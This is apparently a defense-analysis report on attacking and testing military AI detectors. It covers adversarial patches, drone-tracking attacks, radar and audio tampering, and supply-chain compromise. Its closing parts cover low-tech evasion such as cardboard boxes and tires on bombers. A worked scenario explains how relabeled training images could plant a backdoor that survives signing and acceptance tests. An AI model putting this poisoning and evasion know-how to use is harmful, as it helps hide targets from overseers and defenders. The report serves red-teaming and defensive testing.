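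Shrestha and colleagues also offer a reason why patches do so well when tested on a computer. They computed a separate pattern for each of 24 frames, and every pattern succeeded, even when they allowed only printable colors. A single printable decal, designed to work for all vehicles, heights and positions, succeeded in 42% of the same frames. A crew in the field can't fit the pattern to each image, because it has to paint the truck before it knows where the drone will be.

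They then printed decals and photographed them. The attack did not detectably carry over, but the test was too small to show whether it had failed completely or worked as well as predicted. The simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate, and the test put an upper limit of 13.3% on the true rate.

The best evidence against a ceiling of 100 feet comes from *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), which reports on printed patches a little over a meter long, placed on car roofs and filmed from about 40 and 60 meters. The detector's average confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level from 40 meters, and to between 21% and 75% from 60 meters.

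I would use these figures with care. The attacker again knew everything about the model, an older detector called YOLOv3. The table of field results cites a 2022 experiment by Du and colleagues, so the data may be no newer than RAND's. Lower confidence also doesn't always stop an alert. A score of 0.9 that falls to a fifth of its value becomes 0.18, which would suppress most alerts, but if it falls to three-quarters, it becomes 0.68, and the alert probably still goes out.

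Woo and Lee's digital tests also show how much a patch achieves just by covering things. They scored the detector by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects with identifying them correctly. The score fell from 56 to 6 with a computed pattern on the car's roof and to 20 with a random one, so the random pattern did more than two-thirds as much damage. Strips laid around the car were the most effective attack in the digital tests but did less damage than the roof patch outdoors, where small placement errors may have weakened them. A tester who takes only the best digital attack to the field may therefore miss one that works better there.

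Other recent work on physical camouflage relies on small-scale or staged tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on road signs, notes that physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones because the changes have to survive the sensor. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100% success with a projector and 3D-printed scenes, but on a small number of samples. Photographing a toy car with a phone leaves out haze, mud and vibration, and the experimenter can choose how much of the frame the car fills. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes computed camouflage for people to wear against reconnaissance drones, also criticizes most studies for working with flat images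 and neglecting real-world complexities.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues have a further argument about moving vehicles. Even if a patch fooled the detector 99% of the time, they calculate, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for clever software to track it. The arithmetic is short:

30 frames per second × 0.01 = 0.3 detections per second, and 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 seconds

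A note at the back lists two assumptions, that the video runs at 30 frames per second and that errors are uncorrelated. The whole argument depends on the second, which means that missing the truck in one frame makes the detector no more likely to miss it in the next. But a truck at 50 kilometers an hour moves less than half a meter between frames. The light, the angle and the size of the truck stay nearly the same, so the detector will usually produce the same result. The simulations by Shrestha and colleagues support this, because success in them depended mostly on height and viewing angle, which change slowly.

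If the detector's output instead stays fixed for some period before it can change, with a 1% chance of a detection in each period, the average wait for a detection is 100 times the length of that period.

| How long each answer lasts | Average wait for a detection | Chance of any detection in a one-minute pass |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | Nearly 100% |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 45% |
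| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 6% |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 1% |

In every row, the detector finds the truck in 1% of frames, an average of 18 frames a minute, but those frames come in bunches. In the last row, it finds the truck for the full minute in one pass out of 100 and misses it entirely in the other 99.

If errors were truly independent, a detection would usually last only one frame and look just like a false alarm, so many programs would require detections in several consecutive frames before alerting anyone. If the software required three, the average wait would be about a million frames, or nine hours. RAND's result therefore depends on both independent errors and a tracker that acts on single frames.

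Real footage will fall somewhere between these extremes, because drones circle and trucks turn, and a pattern that works from one angle fails from another. Testers should therefore record the longest unbroken run of missed frames as well as the percentage missed.

### Road signs on four commercial cars

How a product uses its detections can matter as much as the model that makes them. The best test of this comes from civilian cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars from top-selling brands and tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from them. They reproduced three published attacks and computed each against two publicly available detectors, because they had no access to the cars' own software. The cars had five sign-reading functions in total, which made 30 combinations.

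Twenty-eight of the 30 failed completely. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks used on models they hadn't been computed for.

Part of the explanation may be that some cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and drove on. Three of the cars kept the sign in memory until they passed its location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Once Wang and colleagues took this into account, some attacks with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

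This supports the idea behind RAND's calculation, that one correct detection can be enough, but only for a system that retains detections from earlier frames. A tool that processes each frame independently and shows the analyst a detection box that flickers on and off gets no such benefit. Planners should ask the developer which kind the program has bought.

The two successes deserve as much attention as the 28 failures. Both attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the same car and worked in all three runs, although in the original papers they had carried over to other models less than half the time. The 6.67% success rate is an average across different products, but an army usually fields many copies of one product, and an enemy who captures a copy can try six patterns and keep the one that works.

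Three runs are very few. An attack that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three about once in every twenty series. All the tests also took place in sunshine at 5 miles an hour. The 84 failed runs out of 90 are solid evidence that published attacks often don't carry over to commercial products, but they are no evidence that any particular product is safe.

### Small drones at short range

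RAND was considering surveillance from a distance. Small attack drones fly toward their targets, so they spend at least part of the flight well within 100 feet, where patches did have some effect.

The nearest evidence concerns drones that follow a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked them with a patterned umbrella. A tracking drone typically draws a box around its target and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The pattern makes the tracking model draw the box too small, so the drone reacts as if the target were moving away and flies closer. The umbrella fills more of the picture as the drone approaches, so scale helps this attack, although it defeated the patches on the Jeep.

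On a drone that Xie and colleagues built themselves, with a model they knew completely, the umbrella drew the drone in every time. They also tried it on three commercial drones whose software they had not seen, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, and captured or crashed them. They designed the errors to stay consistent from frame to frame so that software checking for sudden jumps would not detect them. RAND's 3.3-second figure assumes that errors do not persist in this way.

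This does weaken the altitude finding, at least for drones that hover near their target. Xie and colleagues worked mainly with tracking distances of up to 20 meters. But the result is harder to apply to attack drones, because a vehicle's crew would not want to pull a drone carrying explosives closer. They would need a pattern that makes the tracker lose the vehicle, and Xie and colleagues point out that a drone can reacquire a lost target, with an operator's help if necessary.

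The pattern also has very little time to work, because a drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 30 meters in about 1.1 seconds, or 32 frames. By then the drone has found the vehicle from farther away, where the pattern was too small to matter, and it will probably hit if it holds its course. The altitude finding is therefore weakest for a slow drone that relies on its camera to the end. Public tests of computed patterns against armed drones appear to be lacking, so a program that fields such drones would have to run its own.

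### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Most of Zhang and colleagues' radar experiment involved no computation by the attacker, though it is often counted as evidence about computed attacks. Imaging radar builds a picture from reflected pulses. A corner reflector, a cheap three-sided metal object, sends the pulses straight back and shows up as a bright spot. Zhang and colleagues added simulated foot-wide reflectors to radar images of ten types of military vehicle.

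The detector's mean average precision fell from 57 to 32 with a reflector at the center of each vehicle, but stayed at 57 with reflectors scattered at random. Retraining on images with reflectors brought it back up to 56. Zhang and colleagues tried to compute the best positions for three reflectors, but the published search method they used kept getting stuck. When they tried every position on a few images, they found only that reflectors do the most harm when clustered around one vehicle.

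They conclude that reflectors are a poor choice for the enemy because the bright spots attract attention and retraining removes the benefit. But defenders will retrain only if they notice the trick, and Zhang and colleagues concede that attacks which suppress alerts are hard to spot.

For intercepted communications, the researchers tested a speaker-identification model on recordings in Mandarin Chinese. The model named the right speaker 82% of the time on average. They compared a computed attack with three crude ways of spoiling a recording.

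| Change to the recording | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% did significant damage without a listener noticing, but comparing this result with the computed attack's isn't fair. The computed attack's inventors built it to fool speech-to-text software, which it can make transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward." Zhang and colleagues used it against a speaker-identification model instead. A fair comparison would have computed the noise against that model.

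However, the crude changes were much easier to detect than the computed noise. In a statistical plot, the crudely altered recordings stood apart from the clean ones, so the American side could learn to recognize tampering. An enemy would change the sampling rate if it didn't mind being noticed, but it has some reason to compute the noise if it wants the other side to keep trusting its software.

It is doubtful that he could deliver the result by radio. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, even unaltered clips arrived with too much static for the software to transcribe. They describe a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only queries to a model and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air. They judge that this field could be approaching operational relevance, but many such tests put the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

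### Combining sensors as a defense

A printed patch does nothing to a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several sensors. They ran no experiment on this. Their evidence is an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, which involved no attack. A test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

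The effect of an attack on one sensor depends largely on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose each of three sensors, one of them a camera, finds a vehicle 90% of the time, raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and errs independently of the others. Then suppose a perfect patch blinds the camera.

| Rule | Detection before the attack | Detection with the camera blinded | False alarms before the attack |
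|---|---|---|---|
| At least two sensors must agree | 97% | 81% | 0.7% |
| Any one sensor is enough | 99.9% | 99% | 14% |

Majority voting loses much of its protection when one sensor fails. Accepting a detection from any single sensor holds up much better, but it floods analysts with false alarms, and an enemy could use decoys to cause more. Zhang and colleagues favor having the software keep a running model of every object in the area and match new detections to it, regardless of how each sensor labels them. This approach would have preserved the pedestrian's track.

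Like the 3.3-second figure, the table also assumes that failures are independent. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems in Tempe failed on the same person at the same time. A tarpaulin or woodland can defeat a camera and degrade other sensors.

A tool that uses only drone video can't check its detections against a second sensor. For that case, Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each image and passing the versions to models trained for different sizes, on the theory that a patch that works at one scale will fail at another. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026) already describes a patch that adapts to scale and hid objects from three versions of the YOLO detector. Those tests used a dataset of aerial images and no printed patch, so they don't show whether the patch would work when filmed by a real camera. The defense proposed by Zhang and colleagues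 is just as untested.

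## Following an intruder from the network to the model

In the field trials in the previous section, the enemy stayed outside the network and could change only what the sensors saw. An intruder, whether a person or an AI agent, can attack the model directly. Smith and Ingram argue that this changes what intruders want. Hackers have traditionally tried to gain privileges, move from machine to machine and steal secrets. In a network that runs AI, they can use the same skills to make the system miss things, report things that aren't there, or answer too late.

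How much this matters for a military program depends on how hard its networks are to break into and whether an intruder would bother with the model.

### Models and data

Smith and Ingram divide an AI system into five parts: learned models, specialized data, software infrastructure, the run-time environment and hardware. There are documented attacks on models and software. For the other three parts, the evidence is mostly laboratory work and flaws that researchers found before any known attack used them.

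Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, often one from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Many of these models are stored as Pickle files, a Python format that saves an object so that another program can rebuild it. A Pickle file can include code that runs automatically when someone loads the model. In early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited this. The site's users got new safeguards, but models using the same method were still appearing in early 2025.

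That figure counts uploads, not victims. The malware was delivered inside a model, but it attacked the computer that loaded the model and left the model's answers unchanged. These cases therefore count as cyber intrusion rather than adversarial machine learning, despite a headline about "malicious AI models."

A defense program can run the current version of its software and still be vulnerable. Keras, a library for building models, once let a model file run code in a similar way. Its developers added a safe mode after version 2.12, but newer versions still load files in the old format using the old, vulnerable code, so an attacker only has to supply such a file.

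An intruder can also change a model's weights without touching its code. Smith and Ingram cite Zehavi and colleagues, who altered the weights of a face-recognition network so that it erred only on specific people. A similar change to the drone-video tool would make it miss one type of missile launcher but find everything else. A malware scanner would find nothing suspicious, because the altered weights would look like any other long list of numbers. However, an administrator could detect the change by comparing the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the original's.

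Data is harder to protect this way because programs change it all the time. Collecting and labeling enough of it is expensive, so most organizations use public or commercial sets, which exposes them to their suppliers and to insiders. The steps that prepare the data are vulnerable too. Software typically rescales the pixel values in each frame before the drone tool's model receives it. An intruder who alters that step changes every image the model receives, while leaving the stored video and the model file unchanged.

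Chatbots take instructions and information in the same form, so the data they read can carry an attack. Researchers disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot assistant through which the documents guiding its answers could make it leak data. In LangChain, a framework that connects language models to other software, a flaw in an arithmetic component let an attacker run any code he chose. Smith and Ingram advise limiting all automation in such systems, which is sensible for a tool that reads captured documents or enemy messages.

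### Software, run-time and hardware

The best-documented software case involves PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models. Its developers publish a test version every night, and in late 2022 that version depended on a component called torchtriton, which they kept in their own package index. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index. Python's installer gives the public index priority by default, so people who installed the nightly version got the attacker's package. It collected usernames, network addresses, system settings and files from the user's home directory, and sent them out.

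The attacker needed to know how an installer chooses between two packages with the same name, not how a neural network works. The victims were developers who installed the nightly build, which a fielded system would never have installed. But developers' home directories often hold credentials for the systems where a program stores its models and data, so the theft could have been the first step in a longer attack.

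A similar attack through TensorFlow, another major library, might have happened on a larger scale. Researchers found mistakes in its automated build system that would have let an attacker publish malicious releases under the project's own name. Nobody is reported to have done so.

The run-time environment is the software that runs the model on its final hardware. A model trained on large servers often has to run on a small computer in a vehicle or aircraft, so engineers compress it. In quantization, they store each weight with less precision, for example 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram point to several studies in which researchers built models that behave well at full precision but misbehave after compression.

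A toy model shows how that is possible. Suppose it reports a vehicle when a score is above zero, and the score is 1.4 times one pixel, plus 1.4 times a second, minus 2.6 times a third. If all three pixels equal 1, the score is 1.4 + 1.4 − 2.6 = 0.2, and the analyst gets an alert. Rounding the weights to whole numbers changes the score to 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so the analyst gets no alert. Rounding errors mostly cancel out in a model that hasn't been tampered with, but an attacker chooses the weights so that for certain inputs the errors all shift the score in the same direction.

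A test team therefore has to test the model in its compressed form, because the full-precision version in a laboratory is a different model from the one in the ground station.

The hardware examples all come from research. In the Hermes attack, researchers had physical access to a graphics processor, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. They recorded the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer and reconstructed the entire model. Attackers are more likely to get such access to an army's equipment than to an office's, because armies lose equipment on the battlefield, as the captured tablets in Ukraine showed. Other researchers have proposed building malicious circuits into the chips themselves. This would be far harder to carry out, and the circuits would be very hard for a red team to find in a few weeks.

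### What an intruder can do once inside

An intruder's simplest option is to steal the model. This provides the enemy with full white-box knowledge, although in RAND's experiment that knowledge gave an advantage of only ten percentage points over knowing nothing. Zhang and colleagues still advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting model parameters and training data. Musser and colleagues note, however, that a model's weaknesses may be short-lived if developers keep retraining it on new data, so an attack computed against the stolen copy may fail on the current version.

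Tampering with weights or training data changes the model's output. Smith and Ingram add two effects that require no change to the model and that academic researchers in adversarial machine learning mostly ignore.

An intruder can delay the tool's alerts without changing the model. Suppose the drone sends 30 frames a second and the tool can just keep up. An intruder then runs other work on the same server, which slows the tool to 20 frames a second. If the software queues the waiting frames, a frame that arrives t seconds into the flight is number 30t in line, and the tool reaches it after 30t/20 = 1.5t seconds. Ten minutes into the flight, alerts come five minutes late, and a truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour has gone about four kilometers by then. The model is as accurate as before, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss the delay.

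The other is a flood of false alarms. Suppose the tool produces 40 alerts an hour, 20 of them for real vehicles, and an analyst can check 120 an hour. If the intruder adds 400 false alerts an hour, the analyst can check only 120 of 440, or 27%. If the real ones are scattered evenly among the rest, she sees five or six of the 20. The intruder has hidden nearly three-quarters of the vehicles from her without causing the model to miss any of them. She will know that something is wrong, though, and may switch the tool off.

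### Poisoning without a break-in

Some attackers can reach the training data from outside. Anyone who publishes images can contribute to a program that takes in public ones, and a dishonest employee at a labeling contractor can supply wrong labels. Smith and Ingram cite work by Jha and colleagues showing that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, so someone hired to draw boxes around trucks already has enough access to do it.

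An enemy can also try to poison a model through the camera. Programs update their models with recent footage because the world drifts away from the old training data, and Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can exploit this drift by supplying crafted inputs. The attack works only if the labels are wrong. If the enemy parks oddly painted trucks under the drone and a person labels them correctly, the next model will be better at finding them. The labels could be wrong if the labelers also fail to see the trucks, or if the program saves money by using the old model's output as labels for the new one. In the second case, every vehicle the old model missed enters the training data as empty road, which reinforces the mistake.

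The number of altered images matters to the defender too, because it determines how many labels someone would have to check. Suppose a program has 100,000 labeled images, and a reviewer picks some at random and compares each label with its picture. The formula used earlier for an empty attack record also gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one false label.

| False labels among 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
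|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 300 |
| 200 | About 1,500 |
| 50 | About 6,000 |

At ten seconds a picture, 1,500 checks take just over four hours, a short time for a weapons program. But a false label doesn't prove an attack, because honest labelers make mistakes too. If they get 1% of the labels wrong, the reviewer will find about 15 innocent errors for every three planted ones. To detect an attack, she has to look for a pattern in the errors, such as the same color on every roof.

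These calculations also can't show how many false labels an attacker needs, which depends on the model, the trigger and the amount of other data. A program can find out by planting its own backdoor in a spare copy of the data and altering more and more labels until the backdoor works.

### Would an intruder bother with the model?

Zhang and colleagues left intruders out of their study because, they reasoned, anyone inside the network could do something more destructive than change pixels. They did not test this assumption, and in the same passage they grant that an intruder could subtly manipulate data while keeping access.

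For a short operation, the assumption looks right. Suppose ten missile launchers pass under the drones each day and the tool normally finds nine. If an intruder wipes the servers, the defenders lose nine detections a day until the program restores the system, or 18 in total if that takes two days. If an intruder instead tampers with the model so that it finds half as many launchers as before, they lose 4.5 a day. Wiping the servers is clearly the better choice for an enemy who needs to be invisible for one day.

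By the end of the fourth day, though, the quiet intruder has also caused 18 missed detections, and if nobody notices for 60 days the total reaches 270. The wipe probably causes fewer than the 18 counted for it, because everyone knows about it and commanders can put people back on watching the video or send other aircraft. But a wipe might take down a whole headquarters instead of one tool, and at a critical time that would do more harm than any number of missed launchers.

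The comparison therefore depends on how long the tampering goes unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues roughly estimate that, after an attack on AI, developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing a software update takes hours. They give no range for noticing the attack, which they call highly variable and dependent on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

Tampering with a model is also harder to attribute than wiping a disk. A wiped disk prompts an investigation the same day, but a tampered model that misses launchers looks like one that is simply bad at detecting them. A wrong label may be a spy's work or a tired contractor's mistake. Even after the program's staff find the fault, they may never learn whether an attacker caused it.

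One serious objection is that checksums can expose tampering even when its effects are subtle, because they detect any change to a file, whether to one weight or a million. A program that compares its installed models with signed originals every night would catch a changed file within a day, well before the quiet intruder catches up. Smith and Ingram recommend exactly these checks. But a signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. If the intruder poisoned the data beforehand, the program will sign the bad model itself, and the nightly checks will find nothing wrong.

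So the place where an intruder tampers matters a good deal, and it also decides what a cleanup achieves.

| What the intruder changed | Reinstall the model from the stored copy | Retrain on the stored data | Retrain on checked data with replaced software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file in the ground station | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Stored master copy of the model | Not fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
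| Labels or images, before the last training run | Not fixed | Not fixed | Fixed |
| A library that the build process downloads | Not fixed | Not fixed | Fixed |

The table assumes that retraining starts from scratch. Developers often save time by starting from the previous model's weights, in which case a change in the master copy may also survive. The step in the right-hand column is expensive, and a program is unlikely to pay for it based on a vague suspicion.

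The study doesn't make the better argument for RAND's position, which is that many intruders will have good reason to leave a model unaltered. The usual alternative to tampering is spying, as in the Russian operation against Ukrainian tablets, rather than destruction. An intruder who can read the tool's alerts learns what the Americans have seen and can infer what they have missed. If he alters the model, he risks discovery and may lose that access.

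That reason weakens as a war approaches, because a blind spot in a tool is useful during an attack. Intelligence about what the tool sees is useful for years, but an enemy who has spent years inside a network can choose when to switch from gathering it to creating a blind spot.

### How easily testers get in

All of this matters only if intruders can get into the networks. Public evidence on whether they can comes mainly from the Pentagon's own testers, and it has long been discouraging. When GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed the cybersecurity of weapon systems in 2018, the department planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on its current major weapons. HSToday gave the review's conclusion in its headline, *Defense Dept. Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Weapon-Systems Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*.

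Later tests continued to find ways in. DOT&E reported that in fiscal year 2023 its assessment teams demonstrated effects that could degrade the missions of combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* describes 49 assessments from the year before and concludes that even a partial move to "zero trust" helps when well-trained people defend the network. A zero-trust network checks each user and device again at every request instead of trusting whoever is already inside. The office added that its ability to portray a nation-state attacker remained limited, so the defenders faced a weaker opponent than they might meet in war.

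DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest figures on survivability, meaning a system's ability to withstand attack and carry on. Of the 12 systems it assessed, the office judged six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable. It attributed the shortfalls primarily to cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems had passed.

Half is better than 30%, but 12 systems are too few to show a trend. If the true rate were still 30%, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of six or more passing. A system can also fail for reasons other than cyber, such as being destroyed by a missile. The result also depends on what the testers could try, since they can't expose weaknesses in a network they aren't allowed to attack. The limitations DOT&E lists for that year include networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing, safety restrictions,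 and unrealistic conditions. DOT&E considered 16 of 26 test efforts fully adequate.

Isolating a network from the internet offers limited protection because an intruder may be able to reach it by entering the building. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E sponsored nine missions in which teams tried to physically enter secure facilities. The teams found weaknesses at multiple sites that would let an intruder go on to enter the networks. DOT&E doesn't publish how many of the nine missions succeeded or how long they took.

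Testers have shown many times that they can get into defense systems, but there is very little public evidence of what they could do to a model once inside. The office's summary of its cyber assessment program for the year lists 72 events and campaigns, only one of which is labeled as concerning AI or machine learning. Some of the others, such as the six on the Joint Fires Network, may also have involved AI, but the summary doesn't label them that way.

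### The Army's prototype network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, is an example of these problems in a system close to the kind this section is about. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract for the prototype, with Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir among its partners. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorizing the prototype, told colleagues in an internal memo to treat it as "very high risk".

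"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg. Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three more had over 200 each that still needed review. ExecutiveGov reported that Chiulli also criticized a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

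The missing log is the most alarming item for anyone worried about quiet tampering. On a network where every user can reach everything and nobody records anything, one captured tablet or stolen password may be enough to reach the data behind a model, and the Army could not find out whose account had changed it.

The companies and the Army disputed how much the memo still mattered. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no one had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing such flaws, which fairly describes the purpose of an early security review. The memo assessed the likelihood of a break-in but didn't report one, and a count of flaws in code includes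 many that no attacker could use.

The program looks healthier a year later. By August 2026 the platform had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials told reporters that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the operational environment, and that scanning continues during use. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. *Army leaders*, an article on the U.S. Army's own website, describes the platform as ready to scale.

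All of that comes from the Army, and the public has no independent test to check it. The measures also address the memo's concerns better than they address the threat to a model. A code scan looks for known mistakes in software, but a model with poisoned weights may contain none. The quarantine tool reacts to unusual behavior, such as an application contacting a strange address. A vision model that no longer reports one kind of truck still takes in frames and puts out boxes, so its activity on the network looks normal.

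### From a contractor's computer to a missing truck

The following example of a complete intrusion against the drone-video tool is invented, but its first step copies the torchtriton case and the rest uses only weaknesses described above.

| Step | Trace it leaves | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the labeling contractor installs a package with a familiar name, and it copies his saved passwords | An unexpected package and some outgoing traffic | The contractor's security staff |
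| The intruder logs in to the contractor's storage as the engineer | A login at an odd hour | The same staff, if they keep and read logs |
| He finds 200 pictures of trucks with something orange on the roof and relabels them as empty road | Edits under a valid name | Someone who compares labels with pictures |
| The program retrains the model, tests it and signs it | None | A tester who tries trucks with unusual objects on the roof |
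| Staff carry the signed model into the classified network | A valid signature | Nobody |
| Months later, enemy crews fix orange panels to their trucks | None, because no alert appears | An analyst who happens to be watching the video |

The program's own staff deliver the model to the classified network, so the intruder never enters that network himself. DOT&E recommends cyber assessments of software factories, where programs build their code, and of relevant supply chains. Testers would look for this sort of path in such an assessment.

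The acceptance test may score the backdoored model higher than a clean one. Programs commonly set aside part of their labeled data for testing. If this one reserves a random tenth, or 10,000 pictures, about 20 of the relabeled trucks will be among them. The backdoored model classifies them as empty road, which matches the false labels, so its answers count as correct. A clean model would detect the trucks and score about 0.2 percentage points lower. To catch the backdoor, the testers need pictures that the contractor has never handled.

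In the field, the orange panel has an advantage over the computed patches of the previous section because it has no fine detail for the camera to average away. It still has to fill enough pixels for the model to react, and haze, mud or a different camera might spoil the color, so an enemy who could not test it beforehand could not be sure it would work.

The intruder can fail at every other step too. If each of the six steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds 0.7⁶ ≈ 12% of the time. At 90% each, it succeeds 53% of the time. An intruder who only wants to read the contractor's files needs just the first two steps, and at 70% each he has a 49% chance of completing both. This is one more reason to expect more spies than saboteurs. But a state can try several contractors at once, and only one attempt has to succeed.

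Defenders can break the chain with little effort by checking labels before retraining. The relabeled pictures match the row for 200 false labels in the earlier table, so 1,500 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But neither kind of tester has this job. A network specialist sees a valid user editing files he is allowed to edit, and a specialist in adversarial machine learning usually receives the model after training.

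## Looking for attacks that need no computation and no break-in

The orange panel in the last example works only because an intruder has already trained the model to ignore it. An enemy can also put something on the truck that was not in the model's training data and hope the model fails, which requires no intruder. The usual lists of threats leave this out. Arif's 2025 article in The Forge, an Australian defense site, warns armed forces about poisoning, evasion and model extraction, but does not mention decoys, nets or paint. A planner who hires network testers for intrusion and specialists in gradient-based attacks for adversarial machine learning may have nobody on the team who would think to test simple physical objects such as a cardboard box.

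### Eight Marines and a robot

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a program called Squad X to give infantry squads AI and robots as partners. The program included a system meant to detect people approaching the squad. Phil Root, who managed the program, later described a test of the detector to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, for Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*.

According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to give it training data. On the seventh day, Root put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up behind the branches of a fir tree. All eight Marines succeeded, although Root said you could hear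 them giggling the whole time.

The story has a good source, since Root ran the program, and DARPA did not deny it. A spokesperson told Business Insider that it appeared to concern an early prototype and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment, but gave no detection rates (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). The date of the game is unclear, but it was probably in the late 2010s, because DARPA (2018) described the program's first full experiment and DARPA (2019) described a later field test with Marines in California. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023.

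DARPA had trained the algorithm to detect people walking, but its design and the details of its sensors are not publicly known. The robot detected none of the eight Marines, but eight is a small sample. By the formula used earlier for an empty attack record, zero in eight is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31%. There was also no control group. If eight Marines had walked up normally and the robot had missed three of them, the box would seem less effective.

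The somersaults do bear on RAND's assumption that a detector's errors are independent from frame to frame. Suppose rolling 300 meters took five minutes, and the detector processed only one frame a second and missed the Marine in 99% of them. If its errors were independent, it would still have had a 95% chance of detecting him at least once. It detected neither man, which suggests that its errors were not independent.

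The Marines knew nothing about gradients and sent the model no queries. However, they had an advantage that an enemy would lack. They had supplied the training data themselves during those six days, so they knew it included nobody in a box.

Scharre blames distributional shift, because the disguised Marines, like the phishing detector's doubtful pages, resembled nothing in the training data. Training rewards a model only for separating the examples it receives, so a detector that has learned "person" from walking figures may have learned little more than an upright shape with moving legs. A human guard would realize that someone was moving the cardboard box across the traffic circle.

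### Tires on the bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tires laid across their wings. By then, Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which locate their targets at the end of the flight by comparing infrared camera images with stored ones. The War Zone, a defense news site, argued that the tires were meant to disrupt this comparison.

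A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, mentioned the trick at a public discussion of AI. With tires on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) took this as confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than that, because Moore was giving a general example in a talk about models and data sets and did not name a weapon or give an error rate. She was also talking about computer vision models, whereas a missile that compares the scene with a stored picture may contain no trained model.

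The two can fail for different reasons. A common way to compare pictures is correlation, which is 1 when the bright and dark areas coincide exactly and about 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. If a and b are the pixel values of the stored picture and the scene, and ā and b̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(b − b̄)²)

Suppose the stored picture has eight pixels, four of bright wing (value 1) and four of dark ground (value 0), and the tires look as dark as the ground.

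| Share of the wing under tires | Correlation with the stored picture |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.58 |
| Three-quarters | 0.38 |

If the missile accepts a match only above 0.7, covering half the wing with tires is enough to protect the bomber. Real missiles compare far more pixels, and their thresholds are secret. Tires may also be warmer or cooler than the ground, which affects an infrared image. But the weakness is easy to understand without any machine learning, because the reference picture is fixed and the aircraft's owner can change how the aircraft looks.

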